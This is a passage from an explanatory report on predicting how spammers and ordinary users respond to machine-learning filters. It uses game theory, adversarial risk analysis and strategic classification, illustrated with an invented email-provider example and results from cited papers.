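where L and b come from the data, the attacker's targets and γ. This is ordinary least squares with the answer restricted to the surface of a sphere. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve it by alternating between two easy tasks. One is a set of linear equations, and the other rescales a vector so that it lies on the sphere. A running correction brings the two answers together. The coefficients of the equations never change, so the computer does most of the work only once. Wei and colleagues report the same accuracy as earlier methods in less time, especially for data with many features that are mostly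 zero.

They also argue that their method always finds the best possible solution. Part of the argument relies on first-order conditions, which the worst point on the sphere also satisfies, so it is sensible to run the method from several starting points and compare the results.

Faster algorithms let an analyst solve larger games and try more assumptions about the attacker, but they don't make those assumptions more accurate. Someone still has to supply z and γ. For smooth games outside this family, Naveiro and Ríos Insua simulate an attacker who improves his attack in small steps. They calculate how a slight change in the defence would alter his final attack, and use the result to adjust the defence. Their method requires the attacker to have a single best response to each defence.

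### When the attacker stays away

Under the squared cost, a very small change has almost no cost to the attacker, so he always makes some change and no defence deters him completely. To predict when he will stay away, the model must also include a cost for attacking at all.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) includes such a cost. Cars exchange safety messages and jointly train a model to spot false ones. The attacker controls some of the cars and alters their genuine training messages to resemble false ones but keeps the label "genuine", so that the model later accepts false messages. The defence finds suspicious training examples and relabels or removes them. The attack is poisoning rather than evasion, but the same reasoning applies to a spam filter because the game depends only on costs and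 chances of success.

Let u be the attack's chance of success without the defence and d its chance with the defence. Attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by a, and defending lowers the defender's payoff by c. A successful attack adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and subtracts 1 from the defender's. Suppose u = 0.8 and d = 0.2.

- If a is below 0.2, attacking pays even against the defence. The defender should use the defence if c is less than u − d = 0.6, but only to limit the damage.
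- If a is between 0.2 and 0.8, attacking pays only when the defence is absent, so the defence can deter the attacker.
- If a is above 0.8, attacking never pays and the defender doesn't need the defence.

In the middle range, the result depends on who moves first. When both sides choose at once, there is no equilibrium in which the defender defends and the attacker stays away, because the defender would then save money by dropping the defence. If c is below 0.6, both sides randomise:

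probability of attack = c / (u − d)

probability of defence = (u − a) / (u − d).

With a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the attacker attacks one time in six, the defender defends half the time, and the defender loses about 0.13 on average. If the defender instead commits to the defence and the attacker can see it, the attacker stays away and the defender loses only c, or 0.1. Committing is worthwhile whenever c is less than 0.8, the loss from an unopposed attack.

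The defender may do even better by committing to a probability of defending. If the attacker knows this probability but can't tell when the defence is on, defending slightly more than half the time is enough to deter him, and the defender's expected loss is just over 0.05. At exactly half, the attacker is indifferent. Naveiro and Ríos Insua call a solution optimistic if it assumes that an indifferent attacker does what suits the defender, and pessimistic if it assumes the opposite. A cautious defender makes the pessimistic assumption and so defends more than half the time.

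If the attacker's cost, a, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and both sides still choose at once, the attacker attacks as often as before, while the defender defends less often, only one time in six. In the simultaneous game of Sagduyu and colleagues, attacks stop entirely only when a exceeds u, the chance of success without any defence, although they conclude that their defence moves the game towards no attack. A better defence lowers d, which makes attacks rarer but doesn't end them unless the defender can commit to it.

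Sagduyu and colleagues measured their attack's success rate in experiments but treated the costs as free parameters. An analyst has to estimate the costs separately, as a fraction of what a successful attack earns.

### Another way into the same system

Suppose the spammer who buys phone numbers can also buy accounts that somebody else has opened, at $1.80 each. At a threshold of 0.9 he still opens his own, because that costs only $1. At 0.8 or 0.7 he buys existing accounts and makes $0.70 on each. A threshold of 0.7 therefore no longer stops him, and is no better against him than 0.8. In general, a defence deters an attacker only if his cheapest remaining route costs more than the attack earns. He may also have a more profitable target at another company, which raises the profit he needs to stay.

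A defence can also make a different attack easier. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), which summarises a university security group's work, gives the example of adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on attacked inputs to protect it against evasion. This training may make the model more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The group's explanation is that many attacks depend on how much a model memorises its training data, which a defence can change as a side effect. The group used this idea to predict two previously unstudied interactions and confirmed both in experiments.

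A spammer has no use for knowing whether someone's data was in a training set, so he won't switch to this attack. Someone looking for private information about the provider's customers might use it. The analyst therefore has to distinguish new routes for an attacker already in the analysis from openings for attackers who were not in it.

Defences can also interfere with each other. Aalto SSG developed a method for predicting this, based on when each defence acts (before, during or after training) and whether a later defence undoes something an earlier one relies on. It was right about 7 of 8 combinations from earlier research and 27 of 30 new ones. These tests measured whether the defences still worked when combined, so they don't show how attackers would respond. But an analyst can use the method to check whether d, the attack's chance of success against the defence, will stay the same once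 the company adds another defence.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The models above assume that the attacker sees the defence perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call this assumption unrealistic and study how an attacker can learn just enough about a classifier to get past it. Vorobeychik and Li, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, extend this work to any classifier that an algorithm can learn efficiently. The assumption therefore fits a patient attacker better after several months than in the first week.

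If the attacker knows less than the model assumes, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. Until the spammer discovers a new threshold of 0.8, he will keep using one-month-old phone numbers and the provider will refuse all of them, so the filter does better than predicted. Deterrence works less well than predicted, because a defence can't deter attackers who don't know about it. In the poisoning example, an attacker who believes the system is undefended attacks and succeeds 20% of the time. The defender then loses 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 on average, compared with the 0.1 predicted by the model with perfect observation. A company therefore has a reason to let attackers see the defence if it wants to deter them, and to hide it if it wants to catch them.

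The defender also has to know the attacker's costs and gains, and near a threshold a small error in either can reverse the forecast. If an account earns the spammer $3.50 instead of $2.50, a threshold of 0.7 stops none of his sign-ups. When Brückner and Scheffer raised the parameter ρ, which scales the sender's costs, from 4 to 1,024, the number of words the sender changed in an average spam message fell from about 32 to fewer than 2.

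Overestimating the attacker can also weaken a defence. Zhou and colleagues compared classifiers designed for attackers who can change anything with classifiers designed for attackers who must keep their input useful. When the real attacks were mild, preparing for unlimited ones reduced accuracy. Classifiers that assumed limited attacks did well across the whole range of attacks tested.

The shape of the cost function affects which features the attacker changes. Lowd and Meek use a linear cost, in which each unit of change to a feature adds a fixed amount, while Brückner and Scheffer use the squared distance. Suppose two features have weights of 2 and 1, changes to either cost the same, and the attacker needs to lower the score by 2. With linear costs he changes only the first feature, by 1. With squared costs he changes the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. An analyst who assumes the wrong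 cost function might predict the right number of successful attacks and still tell the engineers to watch the wrong features. When the attacker's aims are also uncertain, the defender needs to consider a range of possible attackers and assign each a probability.

Most of these models have a single attacker, who often represents a whole population. Suppose half the spammers earn $2.50 per account, the other half earn $4.50, and none can buy existing accounts. A model with one average spammer, who earns $3.50, predicts that everyone stays at a threshold of 0.7, where an account costs $3, and that everyone leaves at 0.6, where it costs $4. But the lower-earning half would leave at 0.7, and the higher-earning half would stay even at 0.6. Zhou and colleagues describe games in which one defender faces several types of attacker, each with its own best response. These games avoid the error but are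 much harder to solve.

Separate attackers may also help one another. Aalto SSG describes cases in which one attacker poisons the training data and makes another's privacy attack more effective. An analyst who predicts each attack separately may conclude that the privacy attack is too weak to be worth attempting, even though the other attacker's help would make it worthwhile.

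## Predicting an attacker whose aims and knowledge are uncertain

The forecast for the account filter assumed that a spammer earns $2.50 from each account, which the e-mail provider can't look up, and that he knew the provider's threshold. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that most game-theoretic work on attacks against machine learning makes assumptions of this kind. To find a Nash equilibrium, each side has to know the other's payoffs and how likely the other thinks each outcome is. In a Stackelberg game the attacker needs to know less, because he sees the defence before he acts, but the defender still has to know the attacker's payoffs and beliefs. Game theorists call such shared information common knowledge, and Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that it exists in security, where attackers try to conceal their payoffs and beliefs.

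Game theory's standard way to relax the assumption, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, gives each player a type that only that player knows. The others assign probabilities to the possible types. But both sides must start from the same probabilities, and each must know that the other does. If the provider thinks that 40% of spammers can buy ready-made accounts, it has to assume that spammers start from the same figure. Rios Insua and colleagues find this requirement hardly more realistic than the assumption it replaces.

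### How adversarial risk analysis works

Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption that both sides share the same probabilities, and is used to advise only one side. The defender writes down its uncertainty about the attacker and works out what the attacker would do in each case it considers possible. The procedure has five steps.

1. Set out the attacker's decision as he would see it: his options, what each outcome is worth to him, and how likely he thinks each outcome is.
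2. Replace every number in it that the defender doesn't know with a probability distribution.
3. Draw one value from each distribution, which gives one possible attacker, and find his best attack a against each possible defence d.
4. Repeat this K times, and count how often each attack comes out best:

   Pr(a | d) ≈ (draws in which a is his best attack against d) / K.

5. Choose the defence with the highest expected payoff, which is

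   sum over all attacks a of Pr(a | d) × U_D(d, a),

   where U_D(d, a) is the defender's average payoff when defence d meets attack a.

The resulting defence need not be part of any Nash equilibrium, because nobody has checked whether the attacker's beliefs about the defender are correct. They may well be wrong, and the distributions can allow for that.

### Three types of spammer

Suppose the spammers would cost the provider 10 a month (in thousands of dollars) if all of them got their accounts through, and proportionally less if only some did. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 produces false positives that cost the provider 1 a month at 0.8 and 5 at 0.7. As before, an account earns a spammer $2.50, and a phone number old enough to pass costs him $1, $2 or $3 at the three thresholds. All these figures are invented, and so are the shares of the three types that the provider has in mind:

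- **Informed (30%).** They know the threshold and buy phone numbers just old enough to pass.
- **Supplied (40%).** They also know the threshold, but can buy existing accounts at $1.80 each.
- **Out of date (30%).** They think the threshold is still 0.9, so they buy one-month-old numbers.

With so few types, the provider can solve each type's problem directly instead of drawing at random. The last three columns show the provider's losses in the first month.

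| Threshold | Informed | Supplied | Out of date | Spam | False positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Get through | Get through | Get through | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | Buy older numbers | Buy accounts | Fail | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.7 | Stop | Buy accounts | Fail | 4 | 5 | 9 |

If the provider had treated all spammers as informed, it would have expected to lose 11 at a threshold of 0.8 and only 5 at 0.7. With three types of spammer, 0.7 looks much worse, and 0.8 is the best choice for the first month.

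But the out-of-date spammers will notice that their sign-ups fail. If they become informed after a month, the monthly loss at 0.8 rises to 11 because they switch to older numbers, while at 0.7 they give up and the loss stays at 9. Over six months the provider loses 54 at 0.7, 60 if it keeps the old threshold and 63 at 0.8. A provider that can't keep changing its filter should therefore choose 0.7.

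So far every spammer has earned exactly $2.50 per account. Suppose instead that those without a supplier could earn anything from $1 to $4, with all values equally likely and the same average. The provider draws, say, 10,000 incomes and compares each with the price of a phone number. About two thirds exceed $2 and one third exceed $3. A threshold of 0.8 therefore deters about a third of the informed spammers instead of none, and 0.7 no longer deters them all. Over six months the provider loses 52 at 0.8 and 65 at 0.7, so the best threshold is 0.8 again.

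### A test on spam

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues used this method to build a spam filter in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (2018). Their filter extends the redesigned filter of Dalvi and colleagues by weighting each possible original message by the estimated probability that the spammer would turn it into the one received.

The researchers used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 e-mails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only which of 54 words each message contained. They trained the filter on three quarters of the messages, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. A simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message. He lost 5 if the filter caught the message and 0.5 if he added a word, and he knew exactly how likely the filter was to block each version. The researchers gave the filter only distributions instead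 of exact values, such as a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the spammer's loss from adding a word.

Rios Insua and colleagues give the main results, with naive Bayes for comparison.

| | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, original mail | 88.6% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, attacked mail | 76.1% | 50% |
| Risk-analysis filter, attacked mail | 91.9% | 17.7% |

The new filter wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate messages. The published figure for naive Bayes is 68%, which must be a misprint, since a filter that blocked that much legitimate mail couldn't be 88.6% accurate. The other figures imply a rate of about 7%.

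The new filter did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the spammer lost so little by adding a word that he almost always did it, so the filter could accept mail that looked like undisguised spam as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues' filter had done the same. The new filter loses this advantage if real spammers don't disguise their mail.

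The spammer's true gains and costs also lay exactly at the centre of the filter's distributions, an assumption that favours the filter. Naveiro and colleagues therefore ran a second test that shifted the spammer's beliefs about his chances of being caught. When he behaved almost as expected, a filter that took his beliefs as known did about as well as one that allowed for a little uncertainty. As his beliefs moved further from the assumed ones, the risk-analysis filter became the more accurate of the two, and its accuracy never fell below 87%. But when the spammer behaved as expected, the filter became less accurate the more uncertainty it allowed for. The second test did not vary his gains and costs, and all the attacks in both tests were simulated.

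Computation limits the method too. If a spammer may add or remove any of 54 words, there are 2⁵⁴ possible versions of a message, about 18 quadrillion, and the filter would need a separate simulation for each possible original. If the spammer may only add words, and at most one, there are no more than 55 possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues also suggest sampling the possible originals and running the simulations in parallel. The filter also needs a model of how often each combination of words occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, which naive Bayes supplies but many modern classifiers don't.

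### Attackers who make mistakes

In each draw so far, the attacker has chosen the best option given his aims and beliefs. Real attackers miscalculate, copy one another and stick to habits. Quantal response models allow for this by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the most common form,

Pr(option) = exp(β × payoff of that option) / sum of exp(β × payoff) over all options.

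The parameter β measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. When β is zero, he chooses at random, and as β grows, he comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose an informed spammer earns $2.50 per account and can only buy phone numbers or stop. His profit is $0.50 per account at a threshold of 0.8, and he loses $0.50 per account at 0.7. A perfect optimiser would always attack at 0.8 and never at 0.7. If β is 5 per dollar, he attacks 92% of the time at 0.8 and 8% at 0.7. If β is 1 per dollar, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the stricter threshold has much less effect. A provider that saw attacks fall only from 62% to 38% couldn't tell from this alone whether its spammers make mistakes or have different incomes. The difference matters because spammers who lose money by mistake may eventually notice and stop.

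Other models limit how far ahead people think. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player doesn't consider the opponent, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to the level below. Suppose the provider hides its threshold and no spammer has a supplier. A level-0 spammer keeps buying one-month-old numbers. A level-1 provider expects this and lowers the threshold to 0.8, which is enough to catch him. A level-2 spammer expects that and buys two-month-old numbers, so a level-3 provider lowers the threshold to 0.7. A level-4 spammer expects that and gives up, and a level-5 provider, expecting no spam, returns to 0.9. The forecast therefore depends on which level the analyst picks.

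Cognitive hierarchy models, which Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 2004, reduce this dependence by having each player respond to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one directly below. The mixture follows a Poisson distribution, so the share of level h is proportional to τ^h / h!. A larger τ means that people generally think further ahead. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40% of opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

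The same regress arises in adversarial risk analysis when the attacker can't see the defence. To predict his attack, the provider needs to know what he expects the provider to do, which depends on what he thinks the provider expects of him. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend continuing this reasoning until the provider has no more information to add, and then using a distribution that favours no answer over another.

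If the two sides meet repeatedly, the defender can instead learn about the attacker. It can assign probabilities to several models of the attacker, perhaps one for each level, and raise the probability of whichever model predicted the latest move. Rios Insua and colleagues tried a simpler version in a repeated game of chicken, where each player wants to be the aggressive one but both lose heavily if neither gives way. Two programs that learned only from their own rewards settled on a poor outcome. When one of them also counted the other's past moves, it reached the outcome that gave it the highest reward.

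An attacker may also distrust his own probability estimates. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed valuing an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, and Bayes-Hurwicz rules combine this with the ordinary expected payoff. Suppose a spammer thinks there is a 70% chance that the threshold is still 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.8. A one-month-old number makes him $1.50 if the threshold is 0.9 and loses him $1 if it is 0.8, for an expected profit of $0.75. A two-month-old number earns him $0.50 either way, so he would buy the newer one if he considered only expected profit. But if he gives the best outcome a weight of 0.4 and the worst a weight of 0.6, the newer number's weighted average is zero. Averaging this equally with the expected profit gives $0.375, which is less than $0.50, so he buys the older number and a threshold of 0.8 fails to catch him.

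### People against a computer attacker

Experiments could show which of these models fits, but the evidence is thin. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) recruited 80 software and IT workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to defend a simulated cloud network. The network had six nodes, each holding a different amount of data. In each of 40 rounds, the participant chose one node to defend while a computer attacker chose one to attack. The attacker captured its node unless the participant was defending it.

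Aref and colleagues took the players' roles from cognitive hierarchy. They treated the attacker, a program that learned from its own rewards without modelling the defender, as level 0 and the human defender as level 1. Half the participants saw the payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts of where the attack was likely to go next, which the researchers computed by applying the quantal response formula to the attacker's estimated payoffs.

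The forecasts made little difference. Participants who saw them protected an average of 85.9% of the data, weighted by value, compared with 85.3% for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. However, with 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. Participants also chose which version to play. Even a careless defender scored well, because the attacker could capture at most one node per round. The attacker moved at random about two thirds of the time in the first ten rounds, which left little to forecast, but only 8% of the time in the last ten. In those last ten rounds, the group with forecasts was 1.5 percentage points ahead, which could still be chance.

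Participants were more clearly influenced by whether their last defence had worked. After a success, they chose the same node again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so 13% and 8% of the time. Choosing at random would give about 17% in every case. Two computer defenders in the same game showed no such pattern. Aref and colleagues think the participants may have weighed losses more heavily than gains, but note that a simple habit of repeating what worked and dropping what failed would produce the same pattern.

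As Aref and colleagues point out, none of this tests cognitive hierarchy theory, because the theory doesn't predict that people will defend better when they can see a forecast. The participants were also defenders, whereas the provider needs to predict attackers. Nobody has shown that spammers have the same habit, but if they do, they will abandon a method soon after it fails, even when it would still be profitable on average, and a new filter will deter more of them than the provider would expect from their profits.

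### Are the distributions just guesswork?

Few companies know what a spammer earns, and even fewer know what he believes. Rajala (2026) met this difficulty in a master's thesis at Aalto University, *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment*, which applied adversarial risk analysis to two smaller organisations, a water utility and a nursing home. The nursing home could choose among measures such as multi-factor authentication, backups that intruders can't alter, and insurance. Predicting a ransom demand required a distribution for what the attacker thought the home would pay, and another for whether he thought it was insured. Rajala found a set of defences for each organisation that offered the best protection for their cost, but reports considerable difficulty in choosing the parameters and in the computation.

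This criticism also applies to equilibrium models, which need the same quantities. A provider that solves a Stackelberg game with an income of $2.50 has still guessed the income, and has also assumed that the guess is exactly right. Naveiro and colleagues similarly point out that, under common knowledge, their filter would give each change the spammer might make a probability of either 0 or 1.

The reply is sound, but it only justifies choosing the method over its rival. A distribution centred on the wrong value can still give a wrong forecast, and a very wide one lost accuracy in the filter tests. The better argument for writing the guesses down is that the defender can then vary them and see which ones affect its decision. Rajala tests the results this way, and argues that the method is useful even if it only rules out defences that do worse than some alternative under all the assumptions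 tried.

In the account filter example, suppose that spammers without a supplier have incomes from $1 to $4. In the months after every spammer has learned the threshold, a threshold of 0.8 is then cheaper for the provider than one of 0.7, whatever share of spammers has a supplier. It is also cheaper than 0.9 as long as that share is below 70%. The provider guessed 40%, so it could be far off and still choose the right threshold. The range of incomes matters more. If 40% is right but all incomes lie within $0.75 of the average, 0.7 becomes the best threshold. The provider would therefore learn more by finding out how much spammers' incomes vary than by counting those with suppliers.

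This check covers only the guesses the provider thinks to vary. The provider assumed that the price of an existing account would stay at $1.80, but a stricter filter would lead more spammers to buy existing accounts. If the extra demand raised the price above $2.50, spammers with a supplier would also stop at a threshold of 0.7, which would then be the best threshold.

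## Predicting what ordinary users will do

The e-mail provider's stricter account filter will also refuse some people who don't intend to send spam. A small shop that is refused a business address can react in four ways. It can adjust, for example by waiting until its phone number is old enough and applying again. It can put up with the friction by appealing, sending proof of identity and waiting for an answer. It can find a workaround, such as signing up through the phone app, where the provider has kept the old threshold. Or it can leave, by switching to another provider or doing without the address.

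These reactions affect the provider differently. A shop that adjusts remains a customer, but makes the age of a phone number a slightly less reliable sign of honesty. Appeals take up staff time. A workaround hides the mistaken refusal, because the provider's records show it followed by a sign-up that looks unrelated. A shop that works around the refusal by buying an existing account also gives money to the people who supply spammers.

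Departures are the hardest to count, since people who expect a refusal may never apply. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that many high-achieving American students from poor families don't apply to selective colleges, although financial aid would typically make those colleges cheaper for them. This is apparently because they have less information about college. A college that studies only its own applicants will miss these students.

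### What false positives cost

A rough formula for the yearly cost of wrongful refusals is

cost = U × f × (a × A + l × V).

U is the number of legitimate sign-ups a year, and f is the share that the filter refuses. Of the people it refuses, a fraction a appeal, and each appeal costs A. Another fraction, l, leave, and each departure loses V in profit.

Suppose the provider gets 600,000 legitimate sign-ups a year and a threshold of 0.7 refuses 1% of them, or 6,000. If 40% of these people appeal at a cost of $5 each, and 20% leave and would each have brought in $40, the average wrongful refusal costs $2 + $8 = $10. The total is $60,000 a year, which matches the $5,000 a month in the previous section's example. (The new figures are invented too.)

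The share of refused applicants who leave is usually the least certain of these numbers, and it can determine which threshold is better. In the version of the example where every spammer earned $2.50 per account and had learned the threshold, the provider lost $9,000 a month at 0.7 and $10,000 at the old threshold of 0.9. If 25% of refused applicants leave instead of 20%, false positives cost $6,000 a month and the stricter threshold of 0.7 loses its advantage.

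Most of the people a filter refuses may be innocent, even if it rarely refuses innocent people. Suppose that in one year a filter wrongly refuses 6,000 honest applicants and stops 90% of the 3,000 sign-ups that spammers attempt. It then refuses 2,700 spam sign-ups, and 69% of all its refusals are mistakes. If the filter persuades most spammers to give up, and their attempts fall to 600, it refuses 540 spam sign-ups and the same 6,000 honest applicants, so 92% of its refusals are mistakes. A manager who looked only at this percentage would think the filter had got worse, even though it had driven most of the spammers away.

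If everybody has to complete an extra step, such as typing in a code from a text message, and 1% of legitimate applicants give up at that point, the provider loses 6,000 customers worth $240,000, four times the cost of the wrongful refusals. Engineers may see the code as gentler because it blocks nobody.

### How users adjust to a published rule

The formula treats f as fixed, and the provider will probably estimate it from past sign-ups. But people who know the rule can change what they submit. Hardt and colleagues introduce this problem with a finding that children do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school used this in admissions, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. They would break no rules, but the number of books would no longer predict much about how well a child will do.

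Their model has four steps.

1. The institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features.
2. Each person works out the cost of changing those features, c(x, y), where x is the present set and y the new one.
3. Acceptance is worth +1 to a person and rejection −1, so moving from one to the other gains 2. A person whom the rule would reject finds the cheapest y that it accepts, and changes to y if c(x, y) is less than 2. Everyone else stays as they are.
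4. The institution anticipates these changes, and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes about people's original features after they have responded.

For a one-dimensional example, imagine that the provider also offers accounts for bulk mail. It gives each firm that applies a score from 0 to 100, based on its mailing list. Recipients want mail only from the firms whose original score is above 50. Any firm can raise its score for $20 a point, without making its mail more welcome, and an account is worth $200 to it. A firm will therefore pay to raise its score by anything less than 10 points. If the provider publishes a threshold of 50, every firm that started above 40 gets an account. If it publishes 60, only firms that started above 50 do, which is what the provider wanted.

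The same idea works with many features if each combination of features has its own cost and moving from one combination to another costs only the difference. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. The institution can then rank people by the cost of their features alone, and use labelled examples to find the threshold that works best after everyone has responded. With arbitrary costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule can take too long to be practical.

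Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. When there was even a small amount of gaming, the method did better than a support vector machine, including when the researchers gave it partly wrong assumptions about how difficult gaming would be. However, the gaming was simulated, and it represented spammers rather than ordinary users.

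A good filter can also look terrible before it is deployed, because ordinary users have not yet adjusted to it. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) gives an example with two spam filters, A and B, and senders who can alter their messages slightly.

| | Errors on mail written for A | Errors on mail written for B |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A** | 20% | 90% |
| **Filter B** | 5% | 25% |

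A provider that uses B and tests A on last month's mail would see errors on 90% of messages and reject A. Most of those errors are legitimate messages (75% of all mail) that fall just on the wrong side of A's boundary. Their senders could get them through with a small edit, and once they do, A's error rate is 20%, below B's 25%. A provider that starts with A makes the opposite mistake and switches to B, which seems to cut errors from 20% to 5%. After the switch, senders adapt and errors rise to 25%.

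### Who pays for a higher threshold

When the provider raises its threshold for bulk mail from 50 to 60, it stops admitting unwanted senders, but a firm with an original score of 52 now has to spend $160 to get an account it already deserved. Milli and colleagues measure this effect by the social burden, the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be sure of acceptance. The average includes people who decide that acceptance isn't worth the money.

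With 1,000 firms spread evenly over the scores from 0 to 100, 500 of them qualified, the provider's choices look like this.

| Published threshold | Unwanted firms admitted | Qualified firms refused | Burden per qualified firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | $0 |
| 55 | 50 | 0 | $5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| 65 | 0 | 50 | $45 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict between the second and fourth columns is general. They assume that looking less qualified takes no effort and that looking more qualified takes more effort the further a person has to move. Then any rule that is more accurate than the rule that would be best if nobody adapted also imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg solution, here a threshold of 60, gives the institution its highest accuracy. It also imposes the heaviest burden of any threshold worth considering, since going above 60 lowers accuracy and adds to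 the burden.

They recommend choosing a point between the two extremes. In the example, going from 50 to 55 keeps out 50 unwanted firms and adds $2,500 to the total burden, or $50 per firm kept out. Going from 55 to 60 keeps out another 50 at $150 each. If each unwanted bulk sender does $100 of harm, a provider that cared about its customers' costs as much as its own would stop at 55. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) shows how to build such a compromise into a classifier's training by adding a term for the social outcome alongside accuracy.

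People also need time to learn a rule, which is another reason not to jump straight to 60. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest starting at the lower threshold and raising it gradually as users catch on. This would spare honest users a burden that at first does little to protect the provider.

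The burden also differs between groups. Suppose new firms have to pay $40 for each point instead of $20. At a threshold of 60, their average burden is $40, twice that of established firms, and the gap grows as the threshold rises. Because an account is worth only $200, new firms won't pay to raise their scores by 5 points or more, so qualified ones that start between 50 and 55 give up. The provider refuses them even though recipients would have wanted their mail.

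A higher threshold can burden one group more than another even when everyone needs the same effort to gain a point. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The researchers assumed that each point took a fixed amount of effort to gain, then calculated the effort needed to reach each possible threshold. For every amount they tried, a higher threshold widened the gap between creditworthy black and white borrowers. They did not observe how much effort these people would have made to raise their scores, or how many would have given up.

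### What secrecy does to honest users

A provider might keep its threshold secret to avoid all this, but secrecy can hurt honest users and, in turn, the provider. Whether it stops attackers depends on the choice of defence.

Suppose the provider sets the bulk-mail threshold at 60, expecting qualified firms to raise their scores, but doesn't publish it. Firms guess that it is 55. Those that start between 50 and 55 pay to reach 55, and those between 55 and 60 do nothing because they think they are safe. The provider refuses both groups. It made no mistakes when it published the threshold, but now it turns away 100 of the 500 qualified firms.

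*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity". The paper measures it on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another, using six features that applicants could change, such as their use of bank cards. The lender used Hardt and colleagues' method. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from some past decisions and adjusted their features accordingly.

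When applicants had seen only a few decisions, the lender's error was about 9 percentage points higher than with a published rule. It was still about 4 points higher when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than a real applicant could expect to see. Small misunderstandings of the rule raise the error this much because people who adjust aim for the boundary, where a slight mistake leaves them on the wrong side. When applicants had seen the fewest decisions, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a published rule.

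Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to simulate applicants who learn from their contacts. The lender had turned down all but one of one applicant's contacts, so she misjudged the rule, altered her details and was refused. She would have been approved if she had left them alone. Another applicant could have qualified with a worthwhile amount of effort, but overestimated the effort needed and didn't try. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research on how unequal access to past decisions leads to unfair differences between groups.

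But Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy sometimes lowers the error. It does so in the bulk-mail example if the provider secretly keeps the threshold at 50 and firms guess 45, because no unwanted firm gets in and no qualified firm pays anything. This lasts only while firms keep guessing too low, and people do try to uncover secret rules. In Germany, for example, campaigners have collected people's credit records to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the credit-scoring company.

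In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider an institution that keeps changing its rule while users know only the earlier versions, as when applicants go by last year's cut-off scores. Users respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst case, the institution makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with published rules, which is 10 times as many if γ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is k, the largest number of different starting profiles that users can make look the same.

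The second factor arises because the institution also loses information when it hides the rule. People who can't pass a published rule leave their features alone, so the institution sees their original features. If the rule is hidden, some people change their features and fail anyway, and the institution can't tell which of the k profiles they started from. These are worst-case limits, not forecasts for a typical institution.

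*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a middle course between disclosing a rule and keeping it secret. The institution announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. For example, an employer might say that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. An applicant who is good at only one has to prepare the other too, and may decide that it's too much work, while an applicant who is good at both doesn't face that extra work.

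Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people want to be certain of acceptance and so prepare for the hardest rule in the set the provider announces. Adding possible rules to that set can then never reduce the burden on qualified people. The most accurate policy usually lies between full disclosure and none. When rules use several features, it can be more accurate than any single rule of the same type would be if nobody adapted. Partial disclosure offers less when the rule is a single threshold. If the provider announces a range of 50 to 60 and uses 50, careful firms aim for 60, so the accuracy and the burden are the same as if it had published 60. But a firm with a score of 45 that takes a chance and raises it only to 50 is accepted, so the provider also needs to know how cautious its applicants are.

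### When honest and malicious users look the same

Ordinary users often need to know why a system refused them, but attackers want to know too. The e-mail provider would rather give full reasons to shops and none to spammers, but both use the same form, so it stopped giving reasons to anyone.

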